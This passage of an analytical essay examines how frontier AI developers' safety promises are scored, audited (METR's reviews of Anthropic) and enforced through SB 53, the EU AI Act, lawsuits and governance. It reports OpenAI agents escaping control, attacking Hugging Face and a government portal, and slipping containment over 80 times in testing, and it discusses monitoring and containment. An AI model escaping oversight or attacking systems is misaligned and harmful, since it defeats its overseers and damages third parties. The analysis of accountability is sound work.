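These marks are reasonable as assessments of documents, but they are weak evidence about the companies' cultures. xAI earned half marks just for saying that it might survey its staff. On the remaining criterion, the tone that leaders set, xAI again got 50%, the same as Anthropic. xAI earned this partly by writing that it "seriously considers safety and security", which any company could write whatever its culture.

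The index's experts judged xAI very differently. They gave it a failing grade on governance, compared with a C for OpenAI, and found no evidence of a meaningful safety team. The SaferAI researchers were scoring promises, so xAI's much higher score for speaking up is not a claim that its staff are freer than OpenAI's to raise a concern. A company's practice can differ greatly from its promises. The Future of Life Institute considers the quality of Meta's whistleblowing policy reasonable, but says Meta undermines the policy by actively enforcing an agreement not to criticise the company.

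The SaferAI researchers themselves warn that a company's documents may understate or overstate what it does in private, and that outsiders can't tell which without an independent audit. Their example of overstatement is Grok 4, which xAI launched without the safety report it had promised. They add that Grok 4's results on hacking tests exceeded specific danger thresholds in xAI's draft framework, and that the final framework, published the month after the launch, no longer included those thresholds.

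A document can also change after someone has scored it. Anthropic's 34% is for the May 2025 version of its policy, which still contained the pause commitment.

### Raising a score with better wording

The SaferAI researchers score a company lower for writing that it "may" do something than for writing that it "will". xAI's draft promised that outside teams would test its safeguards. In the final version, xAI says only that it may show such teams unredacted copies of its publications, and it lost marks on several criteria. Google DeepMind also lost marks after it replaced a promise to update its safety arguments with a statement that it may do so if it considers this necessary.

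This is a sensible way to score a commitment, because a company can hardly break a promise that it "may" do something. Under a law that penalises companies for breaching their own frameworks, that one word could decide a case. But a company can strengthen or weaken its wording without changing what it does.

A company could therefore raise its score substantially by copying other companies' frameworks. The researchers calculated that a framework with the best existing provision on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median. They offer this as evidence that companies could promise much more than they do. But a company could also reach roughly that score by copying those provisions, without changing what its employees do.

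Improving culture alone would add less. Risk governance has 20 criteria, and if all had equal weight, a company that raised its three culture scores from 0% to 75% would add about 2.8 percentage points to its total, nearly the gap between Microsoft (18%) and Meta (21%).

Companies outside the leading five scored highest on 16 of the 65 criteria. The researchers suggest that the leading developers may have something to learn from the others, or that companies with less capable models may find it easy to publish ambitious promises because nobody is likely to test them. If the second explanation is right, the best text may come from the companies whose promises are least likely to be tested.

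A company's grade on the index is harder to raise this way, because the experts who set it also read news reports and look at how models perform in tests. But the institute lists steps that would raise each company's grade "with relatively modest effort", and for four of the nine companies those steps include publishing a full safety framework.

### Whether the assessors agree

Five companies appear in both assessments. The index ranks them in the order Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, and the SaferAI ranking is the same except that Meta is one percentage point ahead of Google DeepMind. Two unrelated rankings of five companies would agree this closely about 4% of the time.

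Another assessor, AI Lab Watch, which also supplied the list of safety papers, disagreed much more about Meta. It gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. The SaferAI researchers explain that AI Lab Watch counted things such as published research, while SaferAI counted only explicit commitments. They add that Meta's framework has more detail on how its models might cause harm.

The SaferAI study and the index rank different companies last on governance. xAI scored 16% in the study, slightly higher than Meta (15%) and Google DeepMind (12%), but the index gave xAI an F, Meta a D+ and Google DeepMind a C-. An outsider interested in culture should give more weight to this difference than to the similar overall rankings.

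Even perfect agreement among the assessors would not show that their scores are right, because they read many of the same public documents. A developer that hid a serious problem would mislead all of them.

### Testing the scores against later conduct

The test of these scores is whether companies with higher scores later behave more safely. The SaferAI researchers left the link between strong commitments and practice to future work. The Future of Life Institute explains how it gathers and grades evidence, but doesn't describe checking its grades against what companies did next.

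Such a check would be difficult with only nine companies, because the correlation between score and later conduct would have to exceed about 0.67 to be statistically significant at the 5% level. If the true correlation were 0.3, similar to the link between safety climate and accidents in older industries, a study of all nine would detect it only about 12% of the time. The true correlation would have to be about 0.8 for the study to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

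Events since 3 June provide an informal check on the scores, with mixed results. Anthropic and OpenAI, the two highest scorers, both paused training and held back models. But the experts had also ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment, and that summer its agents attacked Hugging Face and breached an Australian government portal. High scorers tend to have the most capable models and publish the most, so outsiders hear more about both their restraint and their failures, while the number of incidents at Mistral and DeepSeek is unknown.

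Assessors could collect better evidence by forecasting smaller events. Alongside each grade, an expert could state the probability that a company will publish a safety report on the day it releases its next model, or notify the victims of an incident within a week. Nine companies with four releases a year would produce 36 results for the first forecast alone, although several results from the same company are weaker evidence than the same number from different companies. The experts' forecasts would also have to be more accurate than a simple rule, such as expecting every company to do what it did last time. If they weren't, the grades would add little to what a company's record already shows.

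### Auditing a developer from inside

An outside score can't show what managers said when a test went badly. Brundage and colleagues therefore proposed in January 2026 that independent auditors use confidential information to check developers' safety claims. The auditors would interview staff and see records of how a company makes decisions and divides its computing power. They would examine the whole company, because a model can do harm before any customer uses it.

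Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance. They recommend Level 1, which matches the best current practice, for frontier AI in general. Level 2, their near-term goal for the leading developers, requires more access and less reliance on what the company says. At Level 4, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company, but they don't yet have the techniques or organisation to reach even Level 3. Until they do, a company that prepared its staff for interviews and withheld awkward records might still pass.

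Brundage and colleagues class safety culture among the parts of a company that change more slowly. Auditors would assess these parts in depth from time to time, review major releases and serious incidents as they happened, and use software to monitor whatever changes daily. Occasional assessments may be too infrequent for culture at an AI developer, since OpenAI dissolved its best-known safety team within days of losing the team's leaders. Auditors should probably also reassess culture when a new chief executive takes over or a funding round fails.

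The proposal also covers the auditors' own incentives. They would disclose their financial ties and wait before moving between an audit firm and a developer. They would all work on standard terms, so a company couldn't shop around for a lenient auditor. A separate body would supervise the auditors and could withdraw their accreditation.

Auditors could borrow methods from the nuclear industry, where regulators and operators assess culture with surveys, interviews and observation. A survey can reach everyone with little effort, but it can miss a bad habit that the whole crew shares, as happened on Snorre Alpha. In an interview, the assessor can ask for a recent example and follow it up. Observation shows what people do when the correct procedure is slow, although they may take more care while somebody is watching. At an AI developer, an auditor could read the test results, then sit in on the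 meeting that decides a release and see whether anyone mentions the bad results.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR's work at Anthropic in 2026 comes fairly close to such an audit, though it has dealt more with the company's claims about risk than with its culture. In its May review of Anthropic's first Risk Report, METR (2026) found the report's evidence inadequate but accepted its conclusion that the risk was very low, because other evidence, such as METR's own tests, supported it.

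According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, one weakness was that Anthropic had relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. Even if 16 randomly chosen people all give the same answer, as many as 17% of their colleagues could plausibly disagree. METR also objected to how Anthropic framed the questions, and found that it had counted one missing answer as a "no". Unlike the small sample, that error could be found only with access to the original answers.

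The terms of METR's work varied a lot over the next six months. For a September evaluation of the Claude Mythos 5.1 model, METR (2026) relied largely on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks and an interview with one employee. METR took no payment, and Anthropic could edit the summary before METR approved it. In October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed part of the August Risk Report using only Anthropic's internal version. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any of it, but did neither.

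Anthropic gave METR much deeper access for a separate assessment, which ran from 12 August to 29 October. *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that METR spent eleven weeks at the company with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data, again without payment. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) adds that Anthropic could refuse individual requests, and that METR neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models.

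Anthropic heavily redacted the assessment METR published on 5 November, but METR could still state its main conclusions freely, and it included a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss. Anthropic had removed nothing from the October review, which it could have vetoed, but that review relied on a single report, while the November assessment drew on far more evidence. The number of redactions is therefore a poor measure of a company's openness, and METR's access and its right to disclose the redactions are better ones.

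METR's central estimate was that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times as fast. Its main analysis of benchmark scores gave a figure of 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), and other reasonable analysis choices gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. Readers can check little of this, and METR acknowledged that they have to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

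The interviews and polls also show why assessors should be careful with staff opinion. In informal polls, Anthropic employees estimated that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work, which METR treated as very loose evidence. A researcher who can set up an experiment in an hour still has to wait for the computers to run it, so personal speed is not the same as the company's progress.

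### The understated Risk Report

METR's most useful finding for judging Anthropic's candour came from comparing the public and private versions of the company's *Risk Report* (2026). In the public version, published in August, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate was just below two, which it thought more likely too high than too low, but it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

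METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private version and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two". The difference mattered because Anthropic's own threshold was about two. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) followed the public wording, telling investors that the company did not yet believe its research was moving twice as fast. Less than three months later, AP (2026) summarised METR's finding as around twice as fast as a year earlier.

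Anthropic left out the doubt that would have worried readers most, though the number it published was not false and its best guess was below two. The omission is evidence about culture that neither a framework nor a grade can provide, because it shows how a company described an unwelcome result when it expected few people to see the original. In Anthropic's favour, it gave METR the private version and let METR publish the discrepancy. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He conceded that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but defended them on commercial grounds.

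METR's work may also have had some predictive value. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR as writing that Anthropic appeared to have already crossed its threshold for dramatic acceleration. Mowshowitz published this on 9 November, and the next day Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold. However, the company had already warned that it might do so soon, and METR's findings may have hastened the announcement.

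A review like this still depends on the company's consent. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could have requested an outside review of the August report, but Mowshowitz noted at the time that it had not. METR has no right to return next year, and an evaluator that wants to be invited back has a reason to be tactful. Mowshowitz supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic, which would let lawmakers demand the full report without the company's consent.

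## Whether law and corporate control make promises binding

An evaluator such as METR needs a developer's permission to work inside the company, but a prosecutor can demand documents and a court can order the company to act. Whether these legal powers make a safety promise binding depends on who can enforce it, what counts as a breach and how severe the penalty is.

### California's SB 53

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, and its strictest requirements apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Each of these developers must publish and follow a safety framework on ten subjects, including how it sets danger thresholds, protects unreleased weights and manages the risks of using its models internally.

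SB 53 sets no minimum standard for safeguards. A developer only has to describe its approach to each subject, and its promises are binding only until it withdraws them. It can change its framework whenever it likes if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days, so it could weaken a rule the day before a launch and still comply.

The disclosure rules are firmer. A large developer must publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments by the day it releases a new model, so a six-week wait like the one for Grok 4's safety report could now be a violation. It also can't make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except for statements made in good faith that were reasonable at the time.

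Only the state's attorney general can sue, for at most $1 million per violation. That is about 1% of what the two-week delay cost in the earlier example. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* notes that an earlier, stricter bill, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, linked penalties to the cost of computing power. The maximum penalty under that bill for a serious first violation was 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model. For a $1 billion training run, that would have been $100 million, slightly more than the cost of the delay.

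Developers must also report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger. But most types of incident in the definition require death, injury or a catastrophe, which the law defines as more than 50 people killed or seriously hurt, or more than $1 billion in damage. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, the state said the attack did not meet the threshold (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). A model deceiving its own developer to escape monitoring also counts, but only if this shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

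In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, made the first public accusation under SB 53. It said OpenAI had released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI had put the model in its high-risk category for cybersecurity, which requires protection against models that deceive or sabotage their developer. OpenAI replied that the group had misread the rule and that high hacking ability alone did not trigger those safeguards, but it admitted that the wording was "ambiguous". To win such a case, the attorney general would have to persuade a court that a company had misread its own rule. No penalty under SB 53 was publicly known by early December 2026.

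*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, defends the approach as a way to collect evidence for later rules while the technology is changing quickly. On this view, a small fine matters less because the law mainly serves to produce information. The report says California still has to decide how detailed frameworks must be and how officials should sort through incident reports.

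### New York, Illinois and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act resembles SB 53 but takes effect on 1 January 2027. Developers will have 72 hours to report an incident, and the maximum penalty rises to $3 million for repeat violations. New York's officials can also write detailed rules without new legislation, which California's officials can't do in the same way, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026). New York is still hiring the people who will enforce the act. Its oversight office made its first full-time appointment in September (Spangler, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, 2026), and the attorney general announced a separate AI enforcement unit on 17 November.

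Illinois passed a similar law in July 2026. KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* (2026) identifies it as the first to require outside audits. From 2028, a large developer will have to pay an independent auditor each year to check whether it complies with the law's framework requirements, and will have to publish a redacted copy of the auditor's report.

Unlike the state laws, the European Union's AI Act sets duties that don't depend on what a developer has promised. Since August 2025, providers of the most capable general-purpose models have had to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, report serious incidents and protect their models against theft. On 2 August 2026, the European Commission gained the power to enforce these duties. It can demand information, test a model, order a provider to reduce a risk, and restrict a model's availability on the European market or withdraw it.

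The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with $50 billion in revenue, that is $1.5 billion. A 6.4% chance of paying it would justify the $96 million delay, even for a company with no reputation to lose.

| Law | Who enforces it | Maximum penalty | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Attorney general | $1 million per violation | In force; no penalty publicly known |
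| New York's RAISE Act | Attorney general and a state office | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | Starts 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois's AI safety law | Attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | Starts 1 January 2027; audits from 2028 |
| EU AI Act | European Commission | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million | Enforceable for four months |
| California's unfair competition law | Attorney general, and private parties with fewer remedies | $2,500 per violation, plus court orders | Two suits filed in November 2026 |

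Most leading developers have signed the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, which explains how to meet their duties under the EU AI Act. Signing is voluntary, and a developer can show in other ways that it complies. Meta refused to sign, and xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security.

That chapter calls for developers to promote a healthy risk culture and lists signs of one. These include leaders who set the tone, staff who can challenge decisions, and risk assessors independent enough to resist pressure. Other signs include anonymous surveys in which staff say they are comfortable raising concerns, evidence that the company acts on internal reports, and no retaliation against workers who take concerns about systemic risk to the authorities.

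A regulator could check some of these fairly easily, for example by asking how many reports a company received and what it did about them. The surveys are a weaker indicator because the employer runs them and has an interest in the result, and Snorre Alpha had a blowout after a favourable survey. The Commission is unlikely to fine anyone just for a poor tone at the top. The culture provisions are more likely to matter after an incident, when investigators want to know whether staff had warned their managers.

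State AI laws in the United States may not last. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes the federal government as having actively opposed them. SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it or where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal agency.

### Suits under older laws

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in mid-November over the Hugging Face attack. The first page of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, but not SB 53. Both cited laws are much older than frontier AI, and neither requires 50 casualties.

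Bonta alleges that OpenAI told the public it tested dangerous models under strict control, while it ignored or missed signs that its agents had already escaped. He blames a culture that puts growth before safety, and says the company broke its internal policies. No court has tested these allegations yet.

If he wins, the case will show that a statement of intent can carry a legal penalty. A developer that publicly describes specific safeguards it doesn't have may have deceived its customers, even if the description was in a voluntary policy or a blog post. The maximum penalty is $2,500 per violation, so it takes 400 to match one maximum fine under SB 53, but courts can count many. In 2022 a California appeal court upheld penalties of about $302 million against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of surgical mesh, at $1,250 for each communication. In this case, the court could also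 order OpenAI to improve its containment, which may matter more than the penalties.

This route is weaker against vague statements than precise ones. Courts usually treat "we take safety seriously" as a boast that no reasonable customer relies on, so a company that fears such suits has reason to describe its safeguards vaguely.

Public Citizen and other nonprofits filed a more ambitious suit in San Francisco on 12 November against OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division. They want the court to block further development of the most advanced models. Claims Journal reports that they also rely on California's law against unfair business practices and cite company leaders' warnings that AI could threaten humanity.

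An order against all five companies would ease the competitive problem, since none of them would have to stop alone. But the suit faces obstacles that Bonta's doesn't. Private plaintiffs have to show that the unfair practice cost them money or property, and they can't collect civil penalties. A judge may also be reluctant to halt an industry without a statute specifying when it should stop. And if executives' warnings become evidence against them, their lawyers will advise them to give fewer warnings.

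### What companies promise once the law applies

SB 53 penalises developers for breaking their own frameworks, which gives them a reason to promise less. Williams and Freund note that Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to meet its statutory duties. Less than two months after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic rewrote its voluntary policy and weakened several of its promises.

There are good reasons to doubt that legal force was the main cause of ambitious promises moving into non-binding documents, although the timing fits. Google DeepMind and OpenAI had loosened their frameworks months before California passed the law, and Anthropic gave competition as its main reason. A $1 million fine is a weak motive for a company of Anthropic's size, though its lawyers may worry more about the headlines and lawsuits that would follow a finding against it.

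A better test would be to list every specific promise in a developer's legal framework and in its voluntary policy, then compare how the two lists change over several years. If law has the effect critics fear, developers should remove promises from the legal document or make them vaguer, while keeping the voluntary policy ambitious. Developers in New York and Illinois will face larger fines from January, so any such effect should grow.

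A developer that keeps its voluntary safety policy separate from the framework SB 53 requires may be less protected than it expects. The law defines a framework broadly, as documented protocols for managing catastrophic risks, so a court could decide that the voluntary policy counts as a framework. The law's ban on misleading statements also covers anything a developer says about how it manages catastrophic risk, in any document. Anthropic can drop a promise from its voluntary policy, but it would risk violating this ban if it claimed to be keeping a promise it had broken.

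The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) argues that mandatory transparency is the right starting point because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. This is a fair defence of laws like SB 53, but it doesn't address the problem of weak promises. Of the jurisdictions discussed here, only the EU can require a safeguard that the developer never offered.

### Who can overrule a safety decision

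In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation controlled by the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation. Directors of a public benefit corporation have to balance profit against a stated public purpose. The attorneys general of Delaware and California could have challenged the change, and they used that power to negotiate terms. California's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025) mentions concessions to ensure that "safety will be prioritized".

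According to further detail published by Delaware's attorney general, the company's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests, on safety and security questions. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require safeguards and halt a release, even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. The committee's chair can't sit on the company's board.

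OpenAI's executives therefore can't formally overrule the committee. The Foundation's board could do so indirectly by replacing the committee's members, and most of the Foundation's directors also sat on the company's board when the deal was made. If it did, the attorneys general could go to court, which is the main difference from 2023, when nobody outside the company defended the board's decision to dismiss Sam Altman. The committee is not publicly known to have ordered any of OpenAI's delays in 2026. Bonta's lawsuit named both the Foundation and the company as defendants, so he evidently did not think the new structure had kept the public safe.

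At Anthropic, management and the board make the decisions, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust influences them mainly by electing directors. Anthropic designed the Trust in 2023 to eventually choose a majority of the board. The trustees have no financial stake in the company, but electing directors is a slow way to influence it, since replacing a director takes much longer than launching a model.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy gave the trustees a more direct role when Anthropic decides to proceed partly because its model adds little to the risk rivals already create. Williams and Freund explain that both the board and the Trust must then approve the risk report. This requirement is useful because it applies when Anthropic is most tempted to follow careless rivals. But the board can still revise the policy, and under the 2023 design, a large enough supermajority of shareholders could change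 the Trust without the trustees' consent.

Anthropic's share listing in November 2026 allowed more people to sue it. Investors who bought in the offering can claim damages if the prospectus was materially misleading. Anthropic raised $81 billion, so if a misleading statement about safety later pushed the shares 1% below the offering price, those investors could claim up to about $810 million. Securities law may therefore be a stronger reason for candour than SB 53, but it protects investors rather than the public, and it doesn't stop a company from taking an enormous risk that it discloses truthfully.

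The listing also makes Anthropic's public purpose easier to enforce. Under Delaware law, shareholders can sue a public benefit corporation's directors for failing to balance profit against that purpose. In a private company, the shareholders who sue must own at least 2% of the shares, which would be worth $20 billion if the company were worth $1 trillion. In a listed company, they need only $2 million worth, which a small fund or a group of worried employees could own. They would still be unlikely to win, because the law gives directors wide discretion. That discretion also protects directors who decide to pause if shareholders who wanted the profit sue them.

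Contracts with outside evaluators bind a developer more narrowly. Only the parties can enforce them, and an evaluator that sued would win little money and probably lose its access. METR's right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted something works because METR can use it without going to court. A developer could strengthen such contracts by giving the evaluator a right to publish its conclusions even after the company ends the arrangement.

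OpenAI's latest procedures are strict but remain under its own control. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, OpenAI says it now trains its most advanced models without live internet access and can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order. It also reviews each model before moving it from research to use by staff, and again before release. But OpenAI's managers decide who may order a stop, and they can change the procedures. Still, because OpenAI has described its safeguards in unusual detail, it could face the kind of claim Bonta is already making if it lets them lapse while the public still relies on that description.

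### Whether enforcement needs a good culture

People who prefer to judge developers by culture can make the strong objection that an attorney general can punish only the breaches he or she discovers, and the evidence is inside the company. If staff are too loyal or too frightened to report a breach, the penalty hardly matters.

The OpenAI case partly supports them. According to Bonta's complaint, OpenAI answered his subpoenas with public material, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages. But his office also learned that OpenAI had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, whereas the company had published 19 cases of misbehaving agents by mid-October. The two figures may not count the same kind of event, but OpenAI, though reluctant, still told an investigator something it had not told the public.

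The law can also make staff more willing to report. SB 53 bars developers from punishing certain employees who tell the attorney general, a federal authority or their own managers about a catastrophic danger or a violation of the act. If such an employee sues and shows that the report contributed to the punishment, the company has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same without the report. Large developers must also run an anonymous reporting channel and share the reports with their directors every quarter.

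These protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, criticises late amendments for narrowing the group. An engineer who trains models and notices a skipped test may have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of illegal acts but not necessarily reports of dangers that break no law. New York's act has no whistleblower provisions, according to KPMG's comparison.

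SB 53 also protects employees only when they report to certain people or agencies. Tomek Korbak says OpenAI dismissed him because of how he communicated with METR, an outside evaluator. METR is neither a public authority nor part of OpenAI's management, so the act would not clearly protect a safety researcher who warned it, even though evaluators are often the outsiders best able to understand a warning.

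Legal protection for people who report breaches is more effective when it covers more of the people who know about them. Suppose, as an invented example, that 20 people know about a breach and each independently has a 2% chance of reporting it. The chance that at least one does is about 33%. If legal protection raises each person's chance to 5%, the chance of at least one report rises to about 64%. If the law protects only five of the 20, it rises to about 43%.

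Enforcement therefore depends much less on a company's culture than safe conduct does. One or two people willing to speak may be enough to start an investigation, even if most of their colleagues put the launch first. But the penalty still has to be large. If every report led to the maximum fine, raising the chance of a report from 33% to 64% would add about $300,000 to the expected cost of a breach under SB 53, and more than $450 million under the EU's rules for a developer with $50 billion in revenue.

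Whistleblowers can report only what someone inside the company has noticed. OpenAI says it did not know its agents had attacked Hugging Face until Hugging Face told it days later. Whistleblower protections would not have revealed that attack any sooner. A duty to monitor the agents might have, if an outsider had checked that the monitoring was switched on.
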